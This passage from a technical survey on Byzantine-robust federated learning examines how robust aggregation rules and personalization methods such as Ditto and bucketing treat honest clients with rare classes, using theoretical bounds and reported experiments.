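Wang and colleagues found that Multi-Krum occasionally accepted these clients, but only when several appeared in the same round. This is because an unusual update gets a better Krum score when a similar one is nearby. With ten clients drawn at random from 200, a Southwest client would be the only one in its round about 65 percent of the time, and Multi-Krum would then reject it.

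The rare images here belong to a common class, since CIFAR-10 has many aeroplanes and only the airline is new. The Southwest clients also held ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a server that rejects their updates loses what it could have learned from those images too.

A second experiment measured what such a rejection costs the client. Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. One honest client also received 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. An attacker with mislabelled Southwest planes took part for 50 consecutive rounds. To compare clients, Wang and colleagues used the ratio

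$$\frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the model's accuracies on the data of the worst-served and best-served clients. The ratio is 1 if the model serves all clients equally well and 0 if it gets everything wrong for one of them.

Krum rejected both the attacker and the honest client with the WOW photographs. The resulting model was poor at recognising WOW planes, and the ratio was low. Plain averaging gave a higher ratio but let the backdoor into the model.

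The ratio in this design could fall to about 0.49 if the model misclassified every WOW plane and did equally well on everyone's ordinary images. Each client had about 556 ordinary images, so the WOW photographs made up just over half of the unusual client's data. A client with fewer unusual photographs would barely have lowered the ratio, even if the model had misclassified all of them.

This second experiment is weaker evidence that Krum avoids unusual clients in particular. Krum always keeps just one of the 90 updates, so even a random choice would have picked the WOW client less than once, on average, in 50 rounds. The Multi-Krum results are stronger evidence, because that rule keeps several of the ten updates in each round and still excluded lone Southwest clients.

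Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise to the combined model without rejecting any clients. More noise weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on the whole test set or on ordinary aeroplanes. A defence can therefore harm rare examples without rejecting any clients, and counting rejected clients would not reveal that harm.

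### Rejection of high-loss clients

The most detailed recent count of whose updates filters reject comes from the 2026 paper on FUSE by Sun and colleagues. They tested several filters, including H-nobs, a 2023 method that removes a set number of the longest updates and averages the rest. In each round the server received 14 updates, ten from honest clients sampled from 100 and four from attackers, and H-nobs removed four. They repeated this with seven attacks, four datasets and five random seeds, and recorded rejections during the first 300 rounds.

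They reported the share of attackers removed and the share of honest updates rejected among the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses. The rejection rate for all honest clients can be calculated from these figures. On CIFAR-10, for example, H-nobs removed 63.3 percent of the attackers, or about 2.5 of the four per round. The other 1.5 rejections were among the ten honest clients, a false-positive rate of about 15 percent. The table gives all figures in percent, and the third and fifth columns are calculated this way.

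| Dataset | Attackers removed | All honest clients rejected | Highest-loss fifth rejected | Other honest clients rejected | Highest-loss fifth, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 63.3 | 14.7 | 35.0 | 9.6 | 90.7 |
| MNIST (digits) | 61.1 | 15.6 | 35.7 | 10.5 | 91.7 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 66.1 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 70.2 |
| AGNews (news texts) | 68.6 | 12.6 | 22.2 | 10.1 | 80.0 |

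H-nobs rejected the fifth of honest clients with the highest loss two to four times as often as the other honest clients. On the two datasets where the difference was largest, these clients accounted for almost half of all false rejections.

The last column shows the results under the attack that was worst for these clients. On every dataset, H-nobs removed no attackers under at least one attack. In those cases the attackers' updates were shorter than the longest honest ones, so all four clients rejected in each round were honest, and the false-positive rate was 40 percent. An attacker can therefore make a length filter reject honest clients by keeping its own updates short.

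These rates do not directly measure what rare classes lose. One reason is that the fairness scaling described earlier lengthens the updates of high-loss clients, which probably inflates the rates.

A high loss is also not the same as a rare class. Under label skew, a client's expected loss is

$$F_i = \sum_z \pi_{iz}\, \ell_z ,$$

where $\ell_z$ is the model's average loss on class $z$ and $\pi_{iz}$ is again the share of that class in the client's data. A client has a high loss if it holds many examples of classes on which the model currently does badly. Those classes may be rare, but they may also be common and hard, such as cats that look like dogs. The classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size, and Sun and colleagues used only moderate label skew ($\alpha = 1$). Conversely, a client with a rare class that the model has already learned can have a low loss. The audit is good evidence that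 a length filter puts most of its errors on the clients the model serves worst, and indirect evidence about rare classes.

FUSE, which uses a small set of trusted data, rejected at most 10 percent of the highest-loss updates on any dataset when results were pooled across the seven attacks. But under the worst attack on AGNews, it rejected 68 percent.

### Why an overall rejection rate hides the harm

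Many papers on defences report a single false-positive rate for all honest clients. That rate can be low even when the filter rejects most of a small group. Suppose a system has 990 honest clients, of whom 50 have examples of a rare class, and a filter rejects 30 of these 50 and 19 of the other 940. The overall false-positive rate is 4.9 percent (49 of 990), but it is 60 percent for clients with the rare class and 2 percent for the others.

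The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{FPR} = s \cdot \text{FPR}_{\text{rare}} + (1-s) \cdot \text{FPR}_{\text{other}} .$$

Here $s$ is the rare group's share of honest clients, about 5 percent in the example. Even if the filter rejected all 50 rare-class clients and nobody else, the overall rejection rate would be only 5.1 percent. A filter with a reported rate of 5 percent could therefore be rejecting every client in a group that makes up less than 5 percent of the clients. The 17 and 33 percent that Rahman and colleagues measured for Multi-Krum are also overall rates.

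Reporting the false-positive rate separately for each group solves this problem, but two filters with the same 60 percent rate for the rare group can still do very different amounts of damage. One filter might reject a different 30 of the 50 clients each round, so every client would get through in 40 percent of rounds and the model could still learn from all of them. The other might reject the same 30 clients every time, and the model would never learn from their data. Telling the two apart requires counting how often the server accepts each client over the whole run, as Wang and colleagues did.

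Counting clients can also mislead if they hold different amounts of rare-class data. Suppose 30 of the 50 clients have 100 rare-class examples each, and the other 20 have five each. Rejecting the first 30 removes 60 percent of the rare-class clients but 97 percent of the rare-class examples. This is a realistic worry, because clients with mostly rare-class data tend to send the updates that lie farthest from the rest. When data are this uneven, the share of rare-class examples held by accepted clients is a better guide to what the model can learn.

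Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which clients are honest and which hold the rare class. A researcher who simulates the system knows both, and so can report the rates. The operator of a real system usually knows neither, and needs a measure that does not require seeing the clients' data.

Accuracy on the worst-served clients comes closest to measuring what rare classes lose. Each client can test the shared model on its own data and report the accuracy, although an attacker can lie about it. Sun and colleagues report the average for the worst tenth of clients. On AGNews, without attackers, plain averaging reached 81.5 percent overall and 69.0 percent for the worst tenth. Krum reached 72.7 and 56.9 percent, and the coordinate-wise median 66.8 and 46.5 percent. Compared with plain averaging, the median lowered accuracy by 14.7 points overall and 22.5 points for the worst tenth.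 These runs also multiplied each client's update by its loss.

A defence can raise Wang and colleagues' ratio of worst to best accuracy by making the model worse for the clients it served best. A model that is right 10 percent of the time for every client has a perfect ratio of 1. The worst client's accuracy alone avoids this problem, but it is noisy if that client has little data. With five test examples, one changed answer moves it by 20 points, which is a good reason to average over the worst tenth of clients.

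Client-level measures miss harm within a client. A hospital can see good average accuracy on its patients while the model fails nearly all of those with a rare disease. Detecting this failure requires measuring recall for that disease on a test set with enough cases of it. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about groups defined by attributes such as race or gender, noting that a client can't stand for a group because it may hold data from several. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) reports that three robust training methods can introduce unfairness, which is another reason to measure more than overall accuracy.

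A method with higher overall accuracy can even be worse at detecting the rare class. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) compares methods by accuracy and by F1 score on a minority class. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, and is close to zero if either is. Under attack, plain averaging had an accuracy of 67.7 percent but an F1 score of only 0.030, so it hardly detected the minority class. A method that combined robust aggregation with privacy noise had a lower accuracy, 65.1 percent, but a higher F1 score, 0.119.

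Attacks also harm rare classes. In the same comparison, the F1 score of plain averaging fell from 0.722 without an attack to 0.030 under attack. Robust aggregation without privacy noise scored 0.393 under attack. The comparison has no attack-free run of the robust rule, so it can't show how much of the gap between 0.393 and 0.722 comes from the attack and how much from the rule's treatment of honest clients.

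## The view that one shared model cannot escape the conflict

Some of these losses come from the choice of rule, since the geometric median and Multi-Krum kept classes that Krum lost, but part of the loss may be unavoidable. The argument is that a rule able to withstand any $\hat f$ attackers must be able to disregard any $\hat f$ clients, and will disregard those who differ from everyone else even when they are honest. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) accept that a single shared model faces this conflict, so they give each client a second model of its own.

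### What a robustness guarantee requires

The argument needs a definition of robustness that covers many rules at once. *Fixing by Mixing* supplied the one that most theorists now use. A rule $A$ is $(\hat f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ and any set $S$ of $n - \hat f$ of them,

$$\lVert A(u_1, \ldots, u_n) - \bar u_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert u_i - \bar u_S \rVert^2 ,$$

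where $\bar u_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The set $S$ stands for the honest clients. The server doesn't know who they are, so the inequality has to hold for every possible choice. The expression after $\kappa$ is the variance of the updates in $S$, which measures how much those clients disagree. A small $\kappa$ means that the rule stays close to the honest average even when honest clients disagree a good deal.

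Suppose that $n - \hat f$ of the updates equal the same vector $v$, and let $S$ be the set of these updates. Their average is $v$ and their variance is zero, so the right-hand side is zero for any $\kappa$. The left-hand side must then be zero too, so the rule must return $v$. This holds whatever the other $\hat f$ clients sent, and whether or not they are honest.

In the example with ten clients, eight sent $(1, 0)$ and the server set $\hat f = 2$. Any $(2, \kappa)$-robust rule must therefore return $(1, 0)$. The earlier calculation showed this for five rules, but the proof covers every rule with the guarantee.

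If the two rare-class clients are honest, the right answer is $(0.8, 0.2)$. The squared error of $(1, 0)$ is then 0.08, and the variance of the ten updates is 0.32. With all ten clients in $S$, the inequality holds only if $\kappa$ is at least $0.08 / 0.32 = 2/8$.

Chen and colleagues use the same construction to prove a general bound. Let $\hat f$ clients send 1 and all the others send 0, and let $f \le \hat f$ of those others be attackers who behave just like their neighbours. Among the $n - f$ honest clients, the share who sent 1 is $p = \hat f / (n - f)$. The rule must return 0, so its squared error is $p^2$, while the honest variance is $p(1 - p)$. Dividing one by the other gives

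$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f} .$$

With ten clients, this minimum is 0.11 for $\hat f = 1$, 0.25 for $\hat f = 2$ and 0.67 for $\hat f = 4$. It more than doubles each time $\hat f$ doubles. The construction has no attackers, so the whole error comes from the protection against them.

Some rules come close to the minimum. The trimmed mean reaches it exactly when there are no attackers, according to earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues, who show that a variant of Krum stays within a factor of 84 of it for any $f \le \hat f$. The formula therefore correctly describes how the error grows but could be far off on its size. The coordinate-wise median has no $\hat f$ to lower. With ten clients, its $\kappa$ is $4/6$ even when there are no attackers, which is the minimum for a rule that guards against four.

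Running more rounds doesn't remove the error. Chen and colleagues construct a training problem with a single parameter, in which $\hat f$ clients have their lowest loss at −1 and the rest at 0. Every client, attackers included, trains honestly. The rule follows the majority in each round, so if training converges, it converges to 0. But the honest clients' average loss is lowest at $-\hat f/(n-f)$, which is −0.2 for ten clients with $\hat f = 2$ and no attackers.

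The forced result applies only to groups of $\hat f$ clients or fewer. If three of the ten clients hold the rare class, no eight updates agree. The definition then permits even the plain average, $(0.7, 0.3)$, for any $\kappa$ above 0.28, and the general bound with $f = \hat f = 2$ means that every such rule has a $\kappa$ of at least 0.33. Krum still returns $(1, 0)$, as shown earlier, but the guarantee does not require this.

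### Guarding against too few attackers

Lowering $\hat f$ is the obvious way to protect small groups, but the true number of attackers may then exceed it. Suppose the trimmed mean is used with ten clients and $\hat f = 2$, and three attackers send 6,000 while the seven honest clients send 0. Trimming leaves one attacker's value and five zeros, so the result is 1,000 even though the honest clients all agree. The error has no limit, because the attackers can send any number, however large.

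Chen and colleagues prove that this can also ruin a whole training run. In their example, all honest clients have the same loss, and every attacker sends a value that grows from round to round. The trimmed mean deletes only $\hat f$ of the attackers' values, so the model's parameter grows without bound. They prove that some rules, including the trimmed mean, fail in this way, but not that every rule must.

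Setting $\hat f$ too high therefore causes an error proportional to how much honest clients disagree, while setting it too low can cause an error of any size. Chen and colleagues found that both mistakes did damage in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and they advise never setting $\hat f$ below $f$. An operator who doesn't know $f$ has good reason to choose a high $\hat f$, and most of the resulting error falls on honest groups smaller than $\hat f$.

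### The breakdown point

These bounds concern rules that combine one round's updates. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a limit on any training method, whatever it does from round to round. They describe the disagreement among honest clients with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_{\mathcal H}(w) \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_{\mathcal H}(w) \rVert^2 .$$

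$\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data and $L_{\mathcal H}$ is the average of these losses. $G$ limits the disagreement at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how quickly the disagreement grows as the average gradient gets larger.

Earlier theory used $G$ alone, which rules out some very simple problems. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two clients whose gradients are $w$ and 0, so their variance is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed $G^2$ once $w$ is large enough. The average gradient is $w/2$, so the condition holds with $B = 1$ and $G = 0$.

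Their theorem says that a method can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} .$$

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. For $B = 0$ it is the familiar one half. For $B = 1$ it is one third, and for $B = 2$ it is one sixth. Below the breakdown point an error proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2) f}\; G^2$$

remains. For two attackers among ten clients the fraction is 0.33 if $B = 0$ and 0.5 if $B = 1$, and it grows without limit as $B^2$ approaches 3.

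The proof rests on two situations that the server cannot tell apart. In both, one group of $f$ clients pulls the model toward a point $z$, and another group of $f$ pulls it toward 0. The remaining $n - 2f$ clients also pull it toward 0, but only weakly, because their loss hardly changes as the model moves. In the first situation, the group pulling toward $z$ is honest and the attackers are in the group of $f$ pulling toward 0. In the second, the group pulling toward $z$ consists of attackers. Because the clients behave identically in both situations, any model the server chooses has a large error in at least one of them. A larger $B$ allows the remaining clients' loss to be flatter and $z$ to be farther from 0.

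Rare classes can produce this arrangement naturally. Suppose the model has learned every common class, so that clients without the rare class have gradients near zero. Let $s$ be the share of honest clients who have the rare class, and let them all have the gradient $g$. The average gradient is $s g$ and the variance is $s(1-s)\lVert g \rVert^2$, so without help from $G$ the condition requires $B^2 = (1-s)/s$. Putting this into the theorem gives a breakdown point of

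$$\frac{1}{2 + (1-s)/s} = \frac{s}{1+s} ,$$

which is the point at which attackers are as numerous as the honest clients with the rare class. If one honest client in a hundred has the class, the guarantee fails at about 1 percent attackers. This is what the formula gives for the worst problem with that value of $B$, and a particular rare class may be easier to protect.

In practice, failures occur between these extremes. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a different digit, and between one and nine attackers who sent reversed gradients. They tested Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, each after a step that mixes neighbouring updates. All four failed to converge once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients. That threshold is well below one half, although even a single attacker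 could in principle have cancelled out a digit, because only one honest client held each.

### How many clients must hold a class

Under label skew, honest gradients lie on a simplex with one corner per class. Bao and He's method, BOBA, tries to reconstruct this simplex. Their condition for success is that any $n - 2\hat f$ of the expected honest gradients determine the whole simplex.

This implies a minimum number of holders for each class. Suppose all $n$ clients are honest and $h$ of them have examples of class $z$. If $h \le 2\hat f$, at least $n - 2\hat f$ clients have no examples of it. Their gradients are weighted averages of the other $c - 1$ class gradients, so they cannot determine the corner for $z$. The condition therefore fails, and the guarantee does not cover class $z$.

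The factor of two arises because the server cannot tell which clients are attackers. If $2\hat f + 1$ clients appear to hold a class, up to $\hat f$ of them may be attackers, which leaves at least $\hat f + 1$ honest clients to outvote them. With one fewer client, there could be as many attackers as honest clients.

This requirement is demanding. With 10 clients and $\hat f = 2$, at least 5 must hold the class. With 20 clients and $\hat f = 5$, at least 11 must, and few people would call a class rare if more than half of all clients have it. A guarantee this strong can cover a class that few clients hold only if $\hat f$ is much smaller than in these examples.

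The model can keep a class even when the guarantee does not cover it. Bao and He tested BOBA on MNIST without attackers, using 100 clients, $\hat f = 16$ and McMahan and colleagues' method of dividing the data. That method gives most clients two of the ten digits, so about 20 clients would have held each digit, well below the 33 that the condition requires. BOBA still lost little recall on any digit.

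### Which assumptions the argument needs

Exact agreement among the majority never happens in practice. When updates are noisy, the definition requires only that the result lie within $\sqrt{\kappa V}$ of the majority's average, where $V$ is the variance of the majority's updates. Plain averaging of the ten clients moves the result by a fifth of the distance $D$ between the two groups' averages. Even with the best possible $\kappa$ for $\hat f = 2$, which is one third, this movement is allowed as long as

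$$\tfrac{1}{5} D \le \sqrt{V/3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D \le 2.9 \sqrt V .$$

In the earlier example with noise of length 3, $D$ and $\sqrt V$ are about equal, so a robust rule may give the rare class its full weight. The conflict becomes sharp when the rare-class updates are far from the others compared with the spread among those others. This can happen late in training, once the common-class clients have little left to correct.

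Since the server cannot know whether $(0.8, 0.2)$ or $(1, 0)$ is right, it could return the midpoint, $(0.9, 0.1)$, which is wrong by 0.14 in either case. The definition rules this out because it allows no error when the presumed honest clients agree. The server therefore has to ignore the minority because of the chosen standard of robustness, since its ignorance alone would only force a compromise.

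Bao and He use a different standard, under which a rule is unbiased if, apart from sampling noise, it returns the true average whenever there are no attackers. When there are attackers, they accept an error in proportion to the attackers' share, since an attacker may imitate an honest client. The two standards conflict for the ten clients, because an unbiased rule must return $(0.8, 0.2)$ and a $(2, \kappa)$-robust rule must return $(1, 0)$. The stricter robustness standard has some justification, because a small error adds up if attackers can repeat it in the same direction every round, but the loss from ignoring the same honest clients every round also adds up.

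The proofs also make different assumptions about what the server knows. An $(\hat f, \kappa)$-robust rule uses only the current round's update vectors, so Chen and colleagues' lower bounds don't apply to a server with other evidence. The breakdown theorem still holds if the server keeps a record of past rounds, because the clients answer every query in the same way in both situations. Evidence from outside the training process could separate the two situations, for example if the server's operator has checked that the two unusual clients are real hospitals.

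Labelled data on the server provide only limited help. BOBA uses 20 or 30 trusted examples per class, but its guarantee still depends on Bao and He's condition. The server can use the examples to learn what a gradient for the rare class looks like, but an attacker with such data can send a gradient that looks the same.

All these results describe the worst case. They show that some arrangement of honest data and attackers defeats every method of the kind in question, but an actual deployment may be easier. Allouah and colleagues report one such case, a regression problem with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three attackers. A robust rule trained the model successfully under four well-known attacks, even though the older theory, which uses $G$ alone, gives no guarantee for such a problem. The argument therefore establishes that nobody can guarantee both full protection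 and full inclusion from updates alone, but not how much a given rare class must lose.

### A personal model for every client

Li and colleagues take the conflict in the shared model as given. Methods that give more weight to poorly served clients also give more weight to attackers, they argue, while robust methods may filter out "rare but informative updates". Their method, Ditto, trains a shared model $w^*$ in the usual way and adds a personal model $v_k$ for each client $k$. The personal model minimises

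$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2 ,$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on the client's own data. The second term pulls the personal model towards the shared one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\lambda = 0$ each client trains alone. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal model approaches the shared one.

In each round a selected client does two jobs. It trains the shared model on its data and sends the update to the server as before. It also improves its personal model with steps of the form

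$$v_k \leftarrow v_k - \eta \big( \nabla F_k(v_k) + \lambda (v_k - w_t) \big) .$$

The personal model never leaves the client, so no filter on the server can reject it. If the server discards every update from a hospital that treats a rare disease, the hospital can still use its own cases to train its personal model on what the shared model has not learned.

Li and colleagues work out the best $\lambda$ for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number. The clients' true numbers scatter around a common centre with variance $\tau^2$. Each client has $N_k$ observations of its own number, the same count for everyone, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Without attackers, the best choice is

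$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{N_k \tau^2} .$$

The personal estimate gives the shared value a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If $\sigma^2$ is 20 times $\tau^2$, clients with five observations should use $\lambda = 4$, which gives the shared value a weight of 80 percent. Clients with 500 observations should use $\lambda = 0.04$, which gives it a weight of about 4 percent.

With $f$ attackers, whose numbers scatter around the same centre with a larger variance $\tau_a^2$, the formula becomes

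$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{N_k} \cdot \frac{n}{n\tau^2 + \frac{f}{n-1}(\tau_a^2 - \tau^2)} .$$

For ten clients, two attackers and $\tau_a^2 = 100\,\tau^2$, the best $\lambda$ for five observations drops from 4 to about 1.25, and the weight of the shared value drops from 80 to 56 percent. Li and colleagues prove that the same $\lambda^*$ gives honest clients both the lowest average error and the most even errors, so robustness and fairness no longer conflict in this problem.

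However, this analysis assumes mild attackers. The numbers they send are more scattered than those of honest clients, but don't all shift the result in the same direction. It also assumes that every client has the same expected distance from the centre, but a rare-class client is by definition farther away than most.

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, remove both restrictions. Their attackers can send anything, and each client has its own distance from the average. A client's estimate combines its own average, with weight $1 - \omega$, and the result of a robust rule, with weight $\omega$. (They write $\lambda$ for this weight, but it runs from 0 to 1, unlike Ditto's.) Minimising their bound on the squared error gives, for a large number of clients,

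$$\omega^* = \frac{\sigma^2/N_i}{(1+\kappa)\,\sigma^2/N_i + d_i^2 + \kappa \Delta^2} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between client $i$'s true value and the honest average, $\Delta^2$ is the mean of the squared distances and $\kappa$ is the robustness coefficient of the rule. Even if all clients have the same true value, $\omega^*$ cannot exceed $1/(1+\kappa)$, because the robust rule itself adds error.

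The formula shows that small clients with rare classes are hard to help because they have too little data of their own and the other clients' data point to a different answer. Suppose a client has five observations with $\sigma^2 = 20$, so its own average has a squared error of 4, and let $\kappa = 1/3$ and $\Delta^2 = 1$. A typical client, with $d_i^2 = 1$, should give the shared value a weight of 0.6. If the shared value is exactly the honest average, this cuts the client's squared error from 4 to 1. An unusual client, with $d_i^2 = 25$, should give it a weight of only 0.13, which cuts the error only to 3.5.

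In simulations with 600 clients, a quarter of which were attackers, Allouah and colleagues found that the right weight halved the average error compared with learning alone. They drew the clients' true values from a single bell curve, so the simulation had no separate rare group. They conclude that when honest clients differ noticeably, full collaboration is usually not the best choice under attack, and that clients with simple tasks often do better alone.

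### What Ditto achieved in experiments

Ditto did well in Li and colleagues' own tests. The table shows mean accuracy (%) over honest clients on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with the standard deviation across those clients in brackets.

| Method | No attack | 20% of clients with random labels | 80% with random labels | 20% with scaled-up harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, plain averaging | 80.4 (11) | 77.3 (11) | 57.4 (15) | 31.4 (13) |
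| Each client alone | 62.8 (15) | 62.0 (14) | 60.7 (14) | 62.0 (14) |
| Ditto | 83.4 (9) | 80.2 (10) | 67.2 (13) | 61.3 (13) |

Ditto beat both alternatives in the first three columns. In the last column, where the attack had wrecked the shared model, it did about as well as clients training alone. Across all datasets and attacks, its accuracy was about 6 points higher than the strongest tested robust rule's.

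In these runs, Ditto avoided false rejection by using plain averaging, which left the shared model unprotected, and letting each client correct the damage. Bao and He object that Ditto still requires a robust shared model, and Li and colleagues' results partly support this objection. When 10 percent of the FEMNIST clients sent scaled-up harmful updates, adding norm clipping to the shared model raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5 to 81.3 percent. Any such protection could again lead the server to shrink honest rare-class updates.

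The tests also gave Ditto some help, because Li and colleagues assumed that clients could tell whether they were under strong attack. Clients chose $\lambda$ from one range if they were and from a higher one otherwise. Li and colleagues left backdoors to future work. They measured fairness by the spread of accuracy across clients, which, like other client-level measures, can hide the loss of a single class.

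### Clients with few examples or none

A recent test suggests that Ditto barely helps clients with very little data. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on three text-classification datasets, each split among ten clients with strong label skew ($\alpha = 0.1$). The smallest client typically had about 20 training examples. There were no attackers, and the server used no robust rule.

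The score was the F1 of the worst-served client, averaged over the classes it held. It was computed on the test set for all clients, so a model that gave every text the same label would score badly. Clients training alone did far worse than those sharing a model, and Ditto closed only 4 to 12 percent of the gap. On AG News, a set of news texts, the score relative to a small network trained on the same split was −0.58 for clients training alone, −0.50 for Ditto at its best and +0.12 for the shared model.

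The result depends on how one tests the client. When Naseer and colleagues scored each client only on its own held-out data and again took the worst score, Ditto closed 0, −22 and 23 percent of the gap on the three datasets, with no clear pattern. A model can easily pass such a test by accident, since one that always predicts the same class scores perfectly on a client that has only that class.

Naseer and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.1, 1 and 10, and the score changed by less than 0.05. A much larger $\lambda$ would have brought Ditto closer to the shared model, since the two converge as $\lambda$ grows, and Li and colleagues' formula gives a large $\lambda$ when data are few. The experiment is therefore a fair test of Ditto at the usual settings, but it doesn't refute the theory. It shows that a client with 20 examples may get nearly all its benefit from the shared model. If a filter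 has kept the client's rare class out of that model, 20 examples are unlikely to make up for it.

A client with no examples of the rare class is worse off still. Its own loss $F_k$ contains nothing about how to recognise the class, so whatever its personal model knows about it must come from the shared one. Local training even works against that knowledge. Consider again the bias of class $r$, the constant that the model adds to that class's score. With no examples of the class, the derivative of $F_k$ with respect to this bias is $\bar p_r$, the average probability that the personal model gives the class on the client's data. Once training has converged, the two terms of Ditto's objective balance, so

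$$\bar p_r + \lambda (v_r - w_r) = 0, \qquad v_r = w_r - \frac{\bar p_r}{\lambda} ,$$

where $v_r$ and $w_r$ are the biases in the personal and the shared model. The personal bias is always the lower of the two. With $\bar p_r = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a value that Li and colleagues use under strong attacks, it is lower by 0.2, which cuts the odds the model gives the class by 18 percent before any other parameter changes.

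Personal models can therefore protect a hospital that has enough cases of the rare disease to learn from, but a hospital that has never seen the disease needs the shared model to recognise its first case.

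## The view that updates should be mixed or clipped before they are judged

Some researchers think the usual rules fail because they compare raw updates, and that the shared model itself can be repaired by fixing this. A single client's update may represent only the largest group, but an average of several clients' updates is more representative. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust federated learning, takes this view and offers ways to make honest updates more alike before applying a robust rule.

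Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing average updates and then apply an ordinary robust rule. Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each one can move the result.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing in the 2020 paper that contained the −1 and +1 example. In every round the server

1. shuffles the $n$ clients at random,
2. cuts the shuffled list into buckets of $s$ clients,
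3. averages the updates in each bucket, and
4. gives the $\lceil n/s \rceil$ bucket averages to Krum, a median or another robust rule.

Mixing updates before judging them resembles using larger batches to reduce gradient noise. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained on unbalanced MNIST, with the images shuffled across 16 machines that each used one image per step. The median-based rules stopped at 75 percent accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits. Larger batches solve that problem because each machine then averages over several digits. When each client has only one digit, averaging over randomly chosen clients has much the same effect.

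Suppose the expected squared distance between two honest updates is at most $\rho^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the averages of two buckets, each with $s$ clients who are all honest, is then at most $\rho^2/s$. But one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so if a share $\delta$ of the clients are attackers, the share of contaminated buckets can reach $s\delta$. With 20 clients, five attackers and $s = 2$, half of the ten buckets may be contaminated, and no robust rule works in that case.

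The theory therefore sets

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta_{\max}}{\hat f / n} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the share of bad inputs that the rule can tolerate. In their proofs this is just under a quarter for Krum and just under a half for the geometric and coordinate-wise medians. For ten clients and $\hat f = 2$, the formula gives $s = 2$ for the medians and $s = 1$ for Krum, which means no bucketing at all. In practice, Karimireddy and colleagues found that $s = 2$ was usually enough.

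With this choice of $s$, the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median is at most a constant times $(\hat f/n)\,\rho^2$. For the coordinate-wise median, the bound also grows with the number of parameters. The error disappears as $\hat f$ approaches zero, but only because the buckets grow until one holds every client and the rule becomes plain averaging. An operator who declares two attackers among ten clients gets buckets of two, even if all ten are honest.

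Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that training can reach the exact optimum despite attackers if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data. The theorem requires

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta} ,$$

where $B$ is the measure of disagreement used in the breakdown theorem and $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule. This is little help for a rare class. If one honest client in a hundred has the class and the others have nothing left to learn, $B^2$ is 99. Even with $c = 1$, the theorem then allows fewer than one attacker in 5,940 clients.

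In tests without attackers on the unbalanced MNIST split by class, bucketing recovered much of the lost accuracy. Averaging updates in buckets of two raised Krum's accuracy from 89.9 to 93.3 percent, the coordinate-wise median's from 80.4 to 95.6 percent and the geometric median's from 82.6 to 97.3 percent. About half the original updates came from clients with only the most common digit, but only about 24 percent of the bucket averages came entirely from such clients, so the medians no longer fell in one large cluster.

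Even with bucketing, the models may not have learned to recognise the rarest digits. The four most common digits made up 93.8 percent of the unbalanced test set, and the five most common made up 97.0 percent. The scores after bucketing are roughly what models would get if they recognised only those four or five digits. Karimireddy and colleagues write that bucketing let the rules learn classes in the tail. This is probably true of the fourth most common digit and perhaps the fifth, but we can't confirm it for the rest from overall accuracy.

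In a test with 20 clients, some of them training on wrong labels, Krum without bucketing almost always selected an attacker's update. Buckets of two or three spread its selections more evenly over the clients. In another test, five of 25 clients copied the update of one honest client. Buckets of two raised accuracy from 37.3 to 53.2 percent for Krum and from 78.9 to 91.2 percent for the geometric median, though plain averaging reached 92.7 percent without any defence.

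None of this changes the result in the example, where eight of the ten clients sent $(1,0)$ and two sent $(0,1)$. With $s = 2$, the two rare-class clients share a bucket in one round out of nine, which leaves four averages at $(1,0)$ and one at $(0,1)$. In the other rounds, three averages are $(1,0)$ and two are $(0.5, 0.5)$. Either way, most averages equal $(1,0)$, so both medians still return $(1,0)$.

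If the server instead declares only one attacker, the formula gives $s = 4$, so there are two buckets of four clients and one of two. The rare-class clients fall into different buckets in 71 percent of rounds, and the coordinate-wise median is then $(0.75, 0.25)$. Over all rounds, the median averages about $(0.82, 0.18)$, close to the correct $(0.8, 0.2)$. But two attackers would also fall into different buckets in 71 percent of rounds, and with two of the three buckets they could set the median to any value.

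### Nearest-neighbour mixing

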